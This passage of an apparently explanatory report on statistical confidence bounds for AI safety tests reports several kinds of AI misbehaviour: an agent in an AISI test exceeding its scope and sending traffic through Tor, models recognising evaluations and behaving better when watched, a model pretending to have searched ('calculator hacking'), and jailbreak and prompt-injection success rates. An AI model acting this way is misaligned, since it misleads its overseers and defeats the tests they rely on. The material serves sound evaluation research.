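P(clean template) = [b/(a + b)] × [(b + 1)/(a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1)]

where a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ. For a run with no failures, the developer raises this chance to the power of the number of templates and looks for the p at which the result is 5%. With 120 templates, 25 responses each and ρ = 0.1, the bound is about one in 490.

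The shortcut was therefore too pessimistic in this case. The design effect measures how much clustering spreads out the number of failures from run to run. But whether a run is clean depends only on whether any template produces a failure, so a template that would have produced five failures is no worse than one that would have produced one. The statistical model also distinguishes four failures in one template from one failure in each of four templates, a difference that is lost in a single total.

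The beta-binomial bound still depends on the shape of the beta distribution. Suppose most templates never fail and a few fail on 10% of responses. That also makes ρ about 0.1, but the bound rises to about one in 375.

Estimating ρ is a bigger difficulty. When every response is harmless, the data contain no information about how failures cluster, so the developer has to estimate ρ from something else, such as an earlier version of the model that did fail, or choose a value that is almost certainly too high. If neither is possible, the developer can only use the template-level bound of one in 41.

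### When more clean tests reduce confidence

The calculations above take the correlation as known. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied what happens when the assessor is unsure whether the trials are independent. They considered software such as a nuclear plant's protection system, which must respond correctly whenever it is needed. In their model, the chance of failure can depend on whether the previous test failed. They looked for the lowest confidence in the software's reliability that an assessor's prior beliefs allow.

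They found that if the assessor gives any probability at all to positive correlation, this lowest confidence first rises with the number of clean tests, then peaks and eventually falls towards zero. A simplified example shows why. Suppose the assessor wants to know whether the failure rate is below one in 10,000 and considers three possibilities before testing:

- a 70% chance that the tests are independent and the rate is one in 100,000, which is good enough;
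- a 29% chance that the tests are independent and the rate is one in 1,000, which is too high;
- a 1% chance that the rate is one in 100 and the tests all pass or all fail together.

Updating these beliefs after a run without failures gives:

| Clean tests | Confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70% |
| 3,000 | 97% |
| 30,000 | 98% |
| 100,000 | 96% |
| 500,000 | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% |

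The early tests rule out independent tests with a failure rate of one in 1,000. As the clean record grows, even a rate of one in 100,000 becomes hard to believe. A system with that rate would fail about five times on average in 500,000 independent tests, and the chance of no failures is only 0.7%. If the tests all pass or fail together, the chance of a clean record is 99% however many tests are run. That possibility started with a probability of 1% but becomes the best explanation.

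If one of the 500,000 tests had failed and the rest had passed, the assessor could rule out the possibility that the tests all pass or fail together. Confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would then be almost 100%, compared with 32% after the clean run. The clean run gives less confidence because it leaves that possibility open. Salako and Zhao's *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) establishes this effect for a much wider range of beliefs.

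In their analysis, each failure still means the assessor needs many more clean tests to reach the same confidence, and consecutive failures add more tests than isolated ones do. If the assessor's belief in positive correlation is at least as strong as the prior belief that the system meets its design goal, a few isolated failures can leave the lowest confidence at zero no matter how many clean tests follow.

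A small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the upper bound on the failure rate. Salako and Zhao consider a system that was designed to fail no more than once in 100,000 uses and has run 100,000 tests without a failure. They calculate a 99% upper bound of 4.7 in 100,000 if the tests are certainly independent. If the assessor gives positive correlation a probability of 0.35%, the bound rises to 1 in 10.

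These worst-case results partly reflect the method's pessimistic assumption that any correlation is as harmful as the assessor's beliefs permit. The decline disappears if the system might have no faults, since a perfect system would explain any number of clean tests. With a 70% belief in perfection and a 1% belief in positive correlation, confidence would settle at about 98.6%. Salako and Zhao consider a belief in perfection reasonable for simple protection systems but not for self-driving cars, because those rely on machine learning, as language models do.

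They advise looking for evidence against the bad explanations instead of adding more clean tests. They name two in particular: the tests may be too easy, which the next section covers, or the pass/fail check may be missing failures.

### Failures that the grader misses

A grader's sensitivity, written s, is the share of harmful outputs that it recognizes. If the true rate is p, the grader flags harmful outputs at a rate of only s × p. The chance of a run with no flags is (1 − sp)^n, and setting this to 5% gives:

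p = about 3/(ns)

If a grader flags none of 3,000 independent trials, the upper bound on the rate of harmful outputs is one in 1,000 for a grader that catches all of them. The bound rises to one in 800 if the grader catches 80%, one in 500 if it catches 50%, and one in 100 if it catches 10%. False alarms don't affect this calculation, because there were no flags.

The sensitivity is itself an estimate. Suppose the developer gives the grader 40 responses known to be harmful and it catches 38. The observed sensitivity is 95%, but the true value could easily be lower. If the developer splits the 5% error allowance equally between the two estimates, the lower bound on s is 83%, and the upper bound on p is 3.69/(3,000 × 0.83), or about one in 680.

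This assumes that the 40 responses resemble the failures in the test, and they usually don't. To measure sensitivity, the developer needs examples of harmful output, and the easiest ones to collect are blatant answers to known attacks. The failures that matter for a bound of one in 1,000 are rare and may look different. A grader might catch 95% of plain instructions for making a weapon but only 10% of those hidden in a story or code. If the rare failures are hidden this way, the right bound is one in 100.

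More trials do not help with a harm that the grader never recognizes, because every such failure passes and the results are perfectly correlated in the way that Salako and Zhao feared. The AISI case came close to this. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and noticed the incident because its general security monitoring picked up traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff searched all 122 transcripts only afterwards, using automated scans and expert review. AISI is now auditing past evaluations for similar behavior it may have missed. Until that audit is finished, nobody can count those earlier runs as clean trials for this kind of behavior.

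A developer can reduce the problem by planting some harmful outputs in the test record, including subtle ones, without telling the graders. Experts can also review a random sample of the outputs that passed. But if only one output in 1,000 is harmful, a review of 200 passed outputs will most likely find no harmful ones even if the graders miss them all, so the planted examples provide most of the information.

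### Stopping early and discarding failures

The count also depends on when the testers stopped. As an earlier section showed, extending a test after a failure gives the model extra chances to pass. If a developer checked the bound after every trial and was willing to keep testing forever, they would eventually pass a model whose true rate is exactly at the target, because the observed rate would at some point fall low enough by chance.

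Planning the checks in advance solves this. For a target failure rate of one in 1,000, the developer could allow a 2.5% chance of error at each of two checks. The model passes at the first check with no failures in 3,688 trials, or at the second with at most one failure in about 5,570. A model that fails at the target rate then has at most a 5% chance of passing at either check.

Stopping because of a failure is less of a problem for an upper bound. Suppose a developer plans to stop at the first failure, which comes on trial 3,000. The chance of running 2,999 trials without a failure is (1 − p)^2,999, which gives a bound of about one in 1,000. The usual formula for one failure in 3,000 trials gives a more cautious bound of one in 630. AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of the alert, which alone would not make its bounds too low, but the dependence between its runs is a more serious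 concern.

Disputed failures are harder to handle. Suppose the grader flags 3 of 3,000 responses, and the developer's staff decide on review that two are harmless and that a software error caused the third. Removing all three lowers the upper bound on the failure rate from one in 390 to one in 1,000. The staff may be right about all three, but reviewing only flagged responses can only lower the count, because nobody looks for harmful responses that the grader missed.

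In a number of runs of the AISI test, AISI had set up the prompt incorrectly, so the agent believed it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. Excluding these runs as invalid would be fair only if all of them were removed, including those in which the agent behaved well, which would reduce n as well as k. Some failures would remain, because the agent also went beyond its scope in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

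Developers should write the rules for excluding trials before the test and apply them without knowing whether a trial failed. When reviewers still disagree about whether a response is a failure, the report can give two bounds, one that counts the disputed failures and one that leaves them out.

### What a report has to state

Kaur offers a template for reporting a test without failures. Together with the problems of grading and stopping, it leads to the following minimum for anyone who wants to check a bound:

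- the unit of one trial, with n and k both counted in that unit;
- the number of templates, prompts and responses per prompt, and whether agent runs or campaigns could influence each other;
- the value of ρ and where it came from;
- the Clopper-Pearson bound on the original n and k, and next to it a bound that accounts for clustering;
- the grader's sensitivity and the examples used to measure it;
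- the planned number of trials, the stopping rule and the actual number;
- every excluded trial and disputed failure, with the reason.

None of the nine public documents from AI developers that Kaur reviewed reported how the trials depended on each other. Developers can publish the counts without extra work, but after a run with no failures, they need additional tests to estimate ρ and the grader's sensitivity.

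## Checking that the tests resemble deployment

Every bound so far applies only to queries like those in the test. Suppose the chat model in the running example fails on every query that comes late in a long conversation, and the testers' sampling method produces such a query only once in 100,000 draws. The 3,000 trials then have a 97% chance of showing no failures, in which case the developer reports an upper bound of one in 1,000. That bound is correct for the test distribution, where the true rate is one in 100,000. But if 20% of real queries come late in long conversations, the model fails on one real query in five. A claim about deployment therefore needs the linking assumption that Kaur calls for, which limits how far the two distributions differ.

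Zhou and Wang simulated a milder mismatch. They set a detector's threshold on three groups of artificial examples and applied it to three other groups. The exact binomial method should exceed its error limit in at most 10% of repetitions, and it stayed within that allowance when all six groups were used both to set the threshold and to test it. With separate groups, it exceeded the limit in between 19% and 37% of repetitions. In a second experiment, on telling real signals from machine-generated ones, three unfamiliar generators raised the violation rate from 0% to at most 6%, still within the allowance. A mismatch therefore does not always invalidate a bound, but nobody can tell from clean test results alone whether it has.

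### Two formulas for the gap

The developer can start by sorting queries into kinds and comparing how common each kind is in testing and in deployment:

| Kind of query | Share of tests | Share of deployment | Deployment share ÷ test share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short conversation in English | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Short conversation in another language | 30% | 20% | 0.67 |
| Long conversation | 10% | 40% | 4 |

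The largest ratio in the last column is w, here 4. The failure rate in deployment is the sum, over all kinds, of each kind's share times its failure rate. No share in deployment is more than w times the share in testing, so the deployment rate is at most w times the test rate. After a clean run, the upper bound on the deployment rate is about

3w/n

For the running example, that is 3 × 4/3,000 = 0.4%, or one in 250. Calculating from the long conversations alone gives the same answer. They account for 300 of the clean trials, which limits their failure rate to 1%, and they make up 40% of deployment, which limits their contribution to the overall rate to 40% × 1% = 0.4%. The formula covers the worst case, in which all the failures occur in the kind of conversation that the developer tested least relative to its share of deployment.

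This works only if the tested queries of each kind represent the rest of that kind. If all the test prompts in other languages were French and some users write in Welsh, Welsh queries are a kind of their own with no tests at all, and w is infinite. The developer then needs to estimate π, the share of deployment that is missing from the tests, and assume that all of it might fail:

3w/n + π

If 2% of deployment is missing from the tests and the rest matches them exactly, so that w is 1, the bound is 0.1% + 2% = 2.1%, or one in 48. With w = 4 for the part that the tests cover, the bound is 2.4%, or one in 42. More trials of the same kinds shrink only the first term, so a developer who wants to claim a bound of one in 1,000 must get π below 0.1%, however long the test. If separate evidence shows that the model fails on the missing queries at most 10% of the time, they add 0.2% instead of 2%.

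A developer can also limit how far the deployment failure rate could exceed the test failure rate by multiplying two quantities, as *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) shows. One is the share of tests that would have to change kind for the test mix to match deployment, which is 30% in the table. The other is the difference between the highest and lowest failure rates among the kinds. If no kind fails more than 1% of the time, the deployment rate can exceed the test rate by at most 0.3 percentage points. Without such a cap, the gap could be 30 points, so w is usually the better tool.

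Both w and π have to come from outside the test, for instance from the logs of an earlier model. deVadoss points out that a developer who needs a certificate has a reason to declare an easy mix of queries, and proposes a penalty that grows with the difference between the declared mix and the traffic that later arrives. The penalty limits how much a developer can hide with a false declaration, but in general no finite penalty makes complete honesty the developer's best choice.

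### Benchmark prompts and ordinary queries

Kaur measured how much two popular benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, resemble 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One measure compared the words in each pair of prompts, giving rare words more weight. The other used a neural network that represents sentences with similar meanings by similar numbers. On average, benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other (0.18 and 0.19 on the two measures) as they were to the user queries (0.057 and 0.055).

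That makes the benchmarks a poor sample of ordinary use, but the similarity scores don't determine w or π. A model can refuse two requests that share almost no words, and a small change in wording can turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

Kaur also cautions that a benchmark that imitates attackers could be far from ordinary queries but close to the deliberate attacks that occur in real deployment, some of which are in code or disguised as role-play. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of none and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

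Suppose harmful requests make up 1% of deployment and 100% of the test. If 3,000 trials produce no failures, the bound on the failure rate for harmful requests is one in 1,000. The ratio of their deployment share to their test share is 0.01, so they contribute at most one failure per 100,000 deployment queries. But the test omits the other 99% of deployment. The developer could argue that the model fails no more often on ordinary requests than on harmful ones, in which case the bound of one in 1,000 covers all of deployment. This argument is plausible for weapon instructions but much weaker for lying about completed work, which a harmless request can trigger just as easily.

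### Users who look for failures

Both formulas assume a fixed mix of queries, but attackers change the mix in response to the model's answers. Suppose each attempt at a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's training to refuse, has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of success. A user who tries 1,000 times then has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and can reuse the prompt that worked and post it online. If the testers had a one-in-a-billion chance of drawing that prompt and it grows to 1% of traffic, w is 10 million.

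No single failure rate describes such users, but a developer can report how their chance of success grows with effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does this for automated attackers that adapt over several turns. For a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The card also reports that Astra resisted an average of 99.79% of indirect prompt injection attacks, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while it works. At that rate, an attacker making independent attempts would have an even chance of at least one success after about 330 of them. Attackers who learn from each attempt may need fewer.

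OpenAI took half of a fixed set of jailbreak prompts from an attacker model that had not been used to generate training data. This guards against a test that contains only attacks the model has already learned to refuse, but it cannot cover methods people invent after release.

### When the model recognizes a test

Realistic prompts do not help if the model can still tell a test from deployment and behaves better in the test. Recent models are good at telling the two apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, with questions such as whether the interaction was an evaluation. Given one transcript of each type, the models ranked the evaluation as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did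 best.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) found a much wider gap between OpenAI's own tests and ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4% of production conversations. It relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

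These figures measure what a model can recognize when someone asks. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what it notices unprompted, provided that it answers honestly. Researchers also count how often a model mentions a test without being asked. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly that it was in a test in 0.018% of production traffic and in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from two groups of alignment evaluations, which look for behavior such as scheming. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate of such mentions rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Forkast, a news site, the evaluation company Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort.

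These counts miss cases where a model recognizes a test without saying so. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model does not always say when it is aware of being tested, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model's silence about testing is not evidence that it is unaware.

It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, and some kinds of misbehavior became modestly more common. Anthropic also saw only modest effects for Opus 4.8. Li and colleagues note that recognizing a test can also increase misbehavior, when a model believes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

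### Dropping the recognized trials

deVadoss gives a simple formula for the damage. If the model recognizes a share d of the trials, and recognition lowers its failure rate on those trials by a fraction ε, a true rate of p appears in the test as

p(1 − dε)

A model that fails on 2 in 1,000 real queries would normally have a 0.25% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure. If it recognizes 90% of the trials as tests and never fails on those, its chance rises to 55%.

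The optimistic correction is to drop the trials that the model recognized as tests. If it recognized 1,200 of the 3,000, the remaining 1,800 trials without failures give an upper bound of one in 600. If it recognized 99% of them, as GPT-5.2 could when asked about the traditional evaluations, 30 trials remain and the bound is 9.5%.

This correction assumes that the dropped trials were no more dangerous than those that remain. Suppose 1% of all queries give the model a chance to do serious harm, and in deployment it does so on half of them, for a true rate of one in 200. The test contains 30 such queries, but they look so contrived that the model recognizes them all as tests and does no harm. It also recognizes 1,170 ordinary queries. Dropping all 1,200 leaves the developer with 1,800 harmless trials and a bound of one in 600, which is three times too low. The dangerous queries are now missing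 from the test, so their 1% belongs in π. Adding it gives a valid bound of one in 86.

Models seem most likely to recognize a test in the dangerous cases. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built a simulated workplace for coding agents. On ordinary tasks, models could hardly tell its transcripts from those of AISI's own staff, and the best model picked the simulated one 62% of the time. But when the task offered a chance to sabotage safety research, all the models they compared judged the transcripts more test-like than those from real use. Across the test scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first, and a preview of Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but they say this result is harder to interpret because the models may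 have recognized the tests.

Better simulation may not solve this. Souly and colleagues point out that developers probably do not yet use models for many of these high-stakes tasks, so the task alone gives a model good reason to suspect a test. They add that this suspicion matters less if the same tasks later come up in deployment, because the model would suspect a test there too. In that case, dropping the trials in which the model suspected a test would discard good evidence.

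In a passage that Willison, a software developer, quotes on his blog, Anthropic declined to publish full results for scenarios meant to tempt Claude Haiku 4.5 into blackmail, murder or framing someone for a crime. The model had often said that it was in a test, and the scenarios were variants of only three stories. Anthropic therefore cautiously assumed that the model had also recognized the test in trials where it did not say so, and did not keep those trials.

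### Changes after the test

A bound applies to the system the developer tested. deVadoss ties each claim to a frozen configuration, which includes the model version, instructions, tools, memory and resource limits. After any change to that configuration, the claim no longer carries over automatically. Passing the old tests again is weak evidence that a change was harmless. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) states that for any finite set of tests and any system that passes them, a system with at least one different component also passes. Some altered systems behave identically on everything in the test distribution but produce harmful outputs elsewhere.

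Old trials still apply to any part of deployment that the change cannot affect. Suppose the developer adds a search tool, and separate software turns it on for 2% of queries. The 3,000 old trials still apply to the other 98%. If the 5% error allowance is split between the two parts, 100 new trials with the tool and no failures bound the failure rate on queries that use it at 3.6%, and the bound for the whole system is about one in 520. But if the developer announces the tool in the instructions that accompany every query, any answer could change, and the old trials are no longer certain to apply to any query.

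Suppose a test found two failures in 3,000 trials, and the developer then trained the model to refuse those two prompts. A rerun of the same 3,000 prompts may be clean, but they are no longer a random sample because the developer trained on the two that failed. If 3,000 trials on fresh prompts were clean, they would support an upper bound of one in 1,000 on the failure rate.

The developer can pool the earlier trials with the fresh ones only if the patch made nothing worse. That is a strong assumption, because training a model to refuse one kind of request can change its answers to others. Even then, two failures in 6,000 trials give a bound of one in 950, slightly worse than the bound from the fresh trials alone. Earlier trials are more useful when they had no failures. If the developer had changed the model for some other reason, 6,000 trials without a failure would support a bound of one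 in 2,000 under the same assumption.

Engineers who assess self-driving cars have the same problem with software updates. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, cite methods that carry evidence across a change by assuming the change is an improvement, and others that use data from earlier operation when data from the new version are scarce. They ask how detailed the old records must be. They consider a monitor that either allows a planned maneuver or intervenes, and that can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a danger. Their example counts only decisions made under one set of driving conditions, such as dry city streets in daylight at 10 to 15 meters per second with version 5.2 of the software. In 50,000 such decisions, the monitor raises two false alarms and misses two dangers.

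Salako and Muhammad find that coarser records, such as one that lists four failures without their types, can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively. A chat model developer who wants to reuse old trials should therefore log the model version, instructions, tools, query type and any failure type for each trial. If the log counts needless refusals and harmful answers together, a patch that replaces some refusals with an equal number of harmful answers will appear to change nothing.

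### Tests built from real traffic

The most direct way to keep w and π small is to draw the test from real traffic. Williams and colleagues do this before release by taking conversations from an earlier ChatGPT model, cutting each off after a user message and letting the new model write the next reply. A grader counts the failures to forecast the failure rate after release. Once the model is released, the same grader checks real conversations with it to show how accurate the forecast was. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

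For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their final forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had improved the method after the model's release. The table compares some of the forecasts with the rates in production and with OpenAI's usual test, a set of hard prompts that made earlier models misbehave:

| Behavior of GPT-5.4 | Failures on hard prompts | Forecast from past traffic, per 100,000 replies | Production, per 100,000 replies |
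|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.0% | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Calculator hacking | no such test | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Finding no failures in two of the hard-prompt tests did not mean that the rates in production were zero. When a harmful-content category's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between successive models, the forecasts predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the hard prompts did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4, OpenAI could have done about as well overall by assuming that each rate would match the previous model's, so the forecasts were mainly useful for the behaviors that changed.

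Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst was 21 times too low, for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also reran GPT-5.4 on its own traffic. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the test setup and the production system. If the test setup had copied the production system perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

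A developer could use this track record to set a safety margin. If the model replies to 3,000 past queries without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in the replay is one in 1,000. Allowing for a fivefold error raises the bound to one in 200, and allowing for the worst error on record raises it to one in 48. The margin is an informed guess based on a few releases from one company, so the result is no longer a strict 95% bound.

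Replayed traffic also makes tests harder to recognize. On three measures of evaluation awareness, the rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in production. But when Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of real conversations, they found that the original model still affected how test-like the conversations seemed.

Agents are harder to replay because their work depends on files and websites that have since changed. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools' responses, using the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access. A judge model then tried to pick the real run from a pair. It chose the imitation 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

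Outside auditors rarely have access to a company's logs. Using WildChat instead, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Even OpenAI's sample left out business customers, developers who use the API, conversations with attached files, and users who do not share their data. A bound for the entire service would have to count all that traffic in π.

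Past traffic also contains few or no examples of new uses. If the new model comes with a tool that its predecessor lacked, old conversations cannot show how people will use it. A replay of one million conversations will also probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million.

In the sealed audit that deVadoss proposes, the auditor secretly chooses at random which future user queries to grade, commits to that choice in a form that nobody can read or alter, and grades the answers afterwards. Because the sample comes from real queries, it matches deployment and includes new uses. It also gives the model nothing to recognize as a test, as long as the model can't detect the grading. But the audit can begin only after real users have started using the model.

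## From a per-query bound to a claim about a whole deployment

Suppose now that the 3,000 trials are independent, the grader misses no failures, and real queries come from the same distribution as the test prompts. The developer then has a valid upper bound of one in 1,000 on the failure rate p. The only remaining problem is that the deployment will handle 10 million queries, far more than the 3,000 tested.

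Two formulas bridge it. The expected number of harmful outputs in N queries is

Np

and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^N

The second uses the same chance of a clean run as the bound on p, with N queries in place of n trials. When p is small, (1 − p)^N is very close to e^(−Np), so the chance of at least one failure depends almost entirely on the expected number:

| Expected number (Np) | Chance of at least one |
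|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 10 | over 99.99% |

Jones and colleagues use a more general version, in which each query has its own elicitation probability. To get the probability that at least one query produces the harmful output, they multiply together each query's chance of not producing it and subtract the product from one. In their experiments, this aggregate risk could be high even when no single query was likely to produce the harmful output.

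A failure with per-query rate p is almost certain to appear in N queries only if N is several times larger than 1/p. A failure with a rate of one in a billion has a 1% chance of appearing in 10 million queries and a 95% chance of appearing in 3 billion, which a service that answers a billion queries a day reaches in three days. Angell and colleagues write that even rare unsafe behaviors will inevitably occur at deployment scale, which is true only if the deployment is large enough to meet this condition. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) says more carefully that large-scale use can make such events "eventual certainties".

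Aviation engineers use the same arithmetic. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that a critical aircraft system cause fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies roughly 100 million hours in 30 years, so at that limit the chance of at least one such failure is about 10%. An aircraft has many critical systems, and with ten of them at that rate, the expected number of failures would be one and the chance of at least one would be 63%.

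### A ceiling, not a forecast

Both formulas increase with p, so inserting the upper bound on p gives an upper bound on each result, with the same 95% confidence. In the running example, the expected number of harmful outputs is at most 10 million × 1/1,000, or about 10,000. The upper bound on the chance of at least one harmful output is practically 100%, which is uninformative.

The figure of 10,000 is a ceiling, and the number of harmful outputs the developer should expect could be far lower. A model that never fails would get the same ceiling from the same 3,000 trials, and a model that fails once in a million responses almost always would too. A critic who reports that "the company's own tests predict 10,000 harmful answers" has misread the bound.

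A forecast of zero, which comes from multiplying the observed failure rate by N, would be just as wrong.

### How many clean trials would be enough

The developer can also start from the desired claim and work back to the size of the test. Suppose the goal is to show that the expected number of harmful outputs is at most one. After n clean trials, the upper bound on p is 3/n, so the upper bound on the expected number is 3N/n. Setting this to one gives

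n = 3N

For 10 million queries, that is 30 million clean trials. Even then, the developer has not shown that there will be at most one harmful output. If the expected number is exactly one, the chance of two or more is 26%, and the chance of four or more is 2%.

A stronger claim is that the whole deployment has at least a 95% chance of producing no harmful output. This requires (1 − p)^N to be at least 0.95. Taking logarithms gives a limit on p:

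p ≤ −ln 0.95/N = 0.0513/N

To show with 95% confidence that p is below this limit, the developer needs 2.996/n to be no larger than 0.0513/N:

n = (2.996/0.0513) × N = 58.4N

That is 584 million clean trials. Of the two 95% figures, one is the chance that a deployment at the limiting rate has no failures, and the other is the confidence that the true rate is no higher than the limit.

The multiplier makes more sense if the whole deployment of 10 million queries counts as a single trial. To show that such a trial fails at most 5% of the time, the developer needs, by the usual formula, ln 0.05/ln 0.95 = 58.4, rounded up to 59, trial deployments without a failure. Engineers call this zero-failure testing, which *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes as a well-established technique typically used in mechanical and electrical engineering. It may be practical to run 59 machine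 parts through their working lives, but a developer can't practically rehearse a chatbot's entire deployment 59 times.

Other targets need other multiples of N:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Clean trials needed | For N = 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number at most one | 3N | 30 million |
| At least a 50% chance of no harmful output | 4.3N | 43 million |
| At least a 90% chance of no harmful output | 28N | 284 million |
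| At least a 95% chance of no harmful output | 58N | 584 million |
| At least a 99% chance of no harmful output | 298N | 3 billion |

The experiments in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* used about 1,800 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per graded response, including those used by the grader. At that rate, 30 million trials would take 54 billion tokens, and 584 million would take about a trillion. Even a grader that wrongly flags one harmless response in a million would produce about 30 false alarms in 30 million trials, and somebody would have to investigate each one.

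By the same multiples, 3,000 trials without a failure support a bound of one expected harmful output over the first 1,000 queries. They support a 95% chance of no harmful output only for the first 51.

### Predicting the deployment directly

A statement such as "95% confidence in a 95% chance" is awkward to base a decision on. A developer who accepts a prior can use Bayesian statistics to combine the two figures into a single probability that the next N queries will produce no failures.

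With a uniform prior, the chance that the next trial passes after n clean ones is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If it does pass, there are now n + 1 clean trials, so the chance for the one after that is (n + 2)/(n + 3). Multiplying N of these fractions cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator:

P(no failures in the next N queries) = (n + 1)/(n + N + 1)

When N equals n, this is about one half. A developer who has seen 10 million clean trials can give only even odds that the next 10 million queries will be clean too. Littlewood and Strigini obtain the same result for software that runs continuously, using a prior meant to represent complete ignorance. An engineer with no other evidence would have to watch the software run for a billion hours without a failure to have even odds of another billion.

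Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give figures for software that acts only on demand, such as a reactor's shutdown system. After 4,602 demands without a failure, the uniform prior gives a 99.0% chance that the next 46 will also pass without a failure, falling to 90.2% for the next 500 and 82.2% for the next 1,000. If one failure occurs, the software needs 9,229 demands in total, about twice as many, to regain a 99.0% chance for the next 46.

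In the running example, the uniform prior gives 3,001/10,003,001, so the chance that all 10 million queries are free of harm is 0.03%. The Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on rates near zero, leads to a different formula. For large n, it is approximately

P(no failures in the next N queries) = √(n/(n + N))

The chance of a clean deployment is now about 71% when N equals n, and 1.7% in the running example. That is more than 50 times the figure from the uniform prior. The two also disagree about less demanding outcomes:

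| Prediction after a clean run | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful output when N = n | 50% | 71% |
| No harmful output in 10 million, after 3,000 trials | 0.03% | 1.7% |
| At most 100 harmful outputs in 10 million, after 3,000 trials | 3% | 19% |
| Average number in 10 million, after 3,000 trials | 3,300 | 1,700 |
| Clean trials needed for a 95% chance of no harmful output | 19N | 9.3N |

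The two averages are forecasts, unlike the ceiling of 10,000, but they come largely from the priors. With no failures in the test, one average is twice the other. If the test had found four failures, the averages would be about 16,700 and 15,000, and the choice of prior would hardly matter.

Salako and Muhammad avoid choosing between such priors by searching for the least favorable one consistent with the available evidence. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) do the same in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*.

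The predictions also differ from what the formula (1 − p)^N gives for a known rate. If the developer knew that p was exactly 1/n, the expected number of failures in n further queries would be one and the chance of none would be 37%. With the uniform prior, the expected number is also about one when N equals n, but the chance of none is 50%. This is because p might be much lower than 1/n, and then there will probably be no failures, or it might be higher, and then there may be several.

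### How severity changes the verdict

Whether a ceiling of 10,000 harmful outputs is good enough depends on what harm each one does. Suppose a shop's chatbot sometimes quotes the wrong delivery fee, and each error costs $2 to correct. The expected cost over 10 million queries is then at most $20,000, and the shop can find and refund the affected customers. For this harm, 3,000 clean trials may be enough evidence. If a failure could cause a death, a ceiling of 10,000 would be useless, because it would not rule out a disaster and nobody could reverse the harm.

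A developer should therefore avoid putting mild and severe failures into one count. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* shows how much this can distort a comparison. The study sampled 90 risky prompts 100 times each and projected the observed failure rates onto 100,000 similar queries:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
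| Also other outputs that are not refusals | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| Also gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

Most of GPT-OSS's failures under the broadest definition are gibberish, which is unlikely to help anyone do harm. A buyer who saw only the last row would underestimate how much safer GPT-OSS was than Gemma on these prompts.

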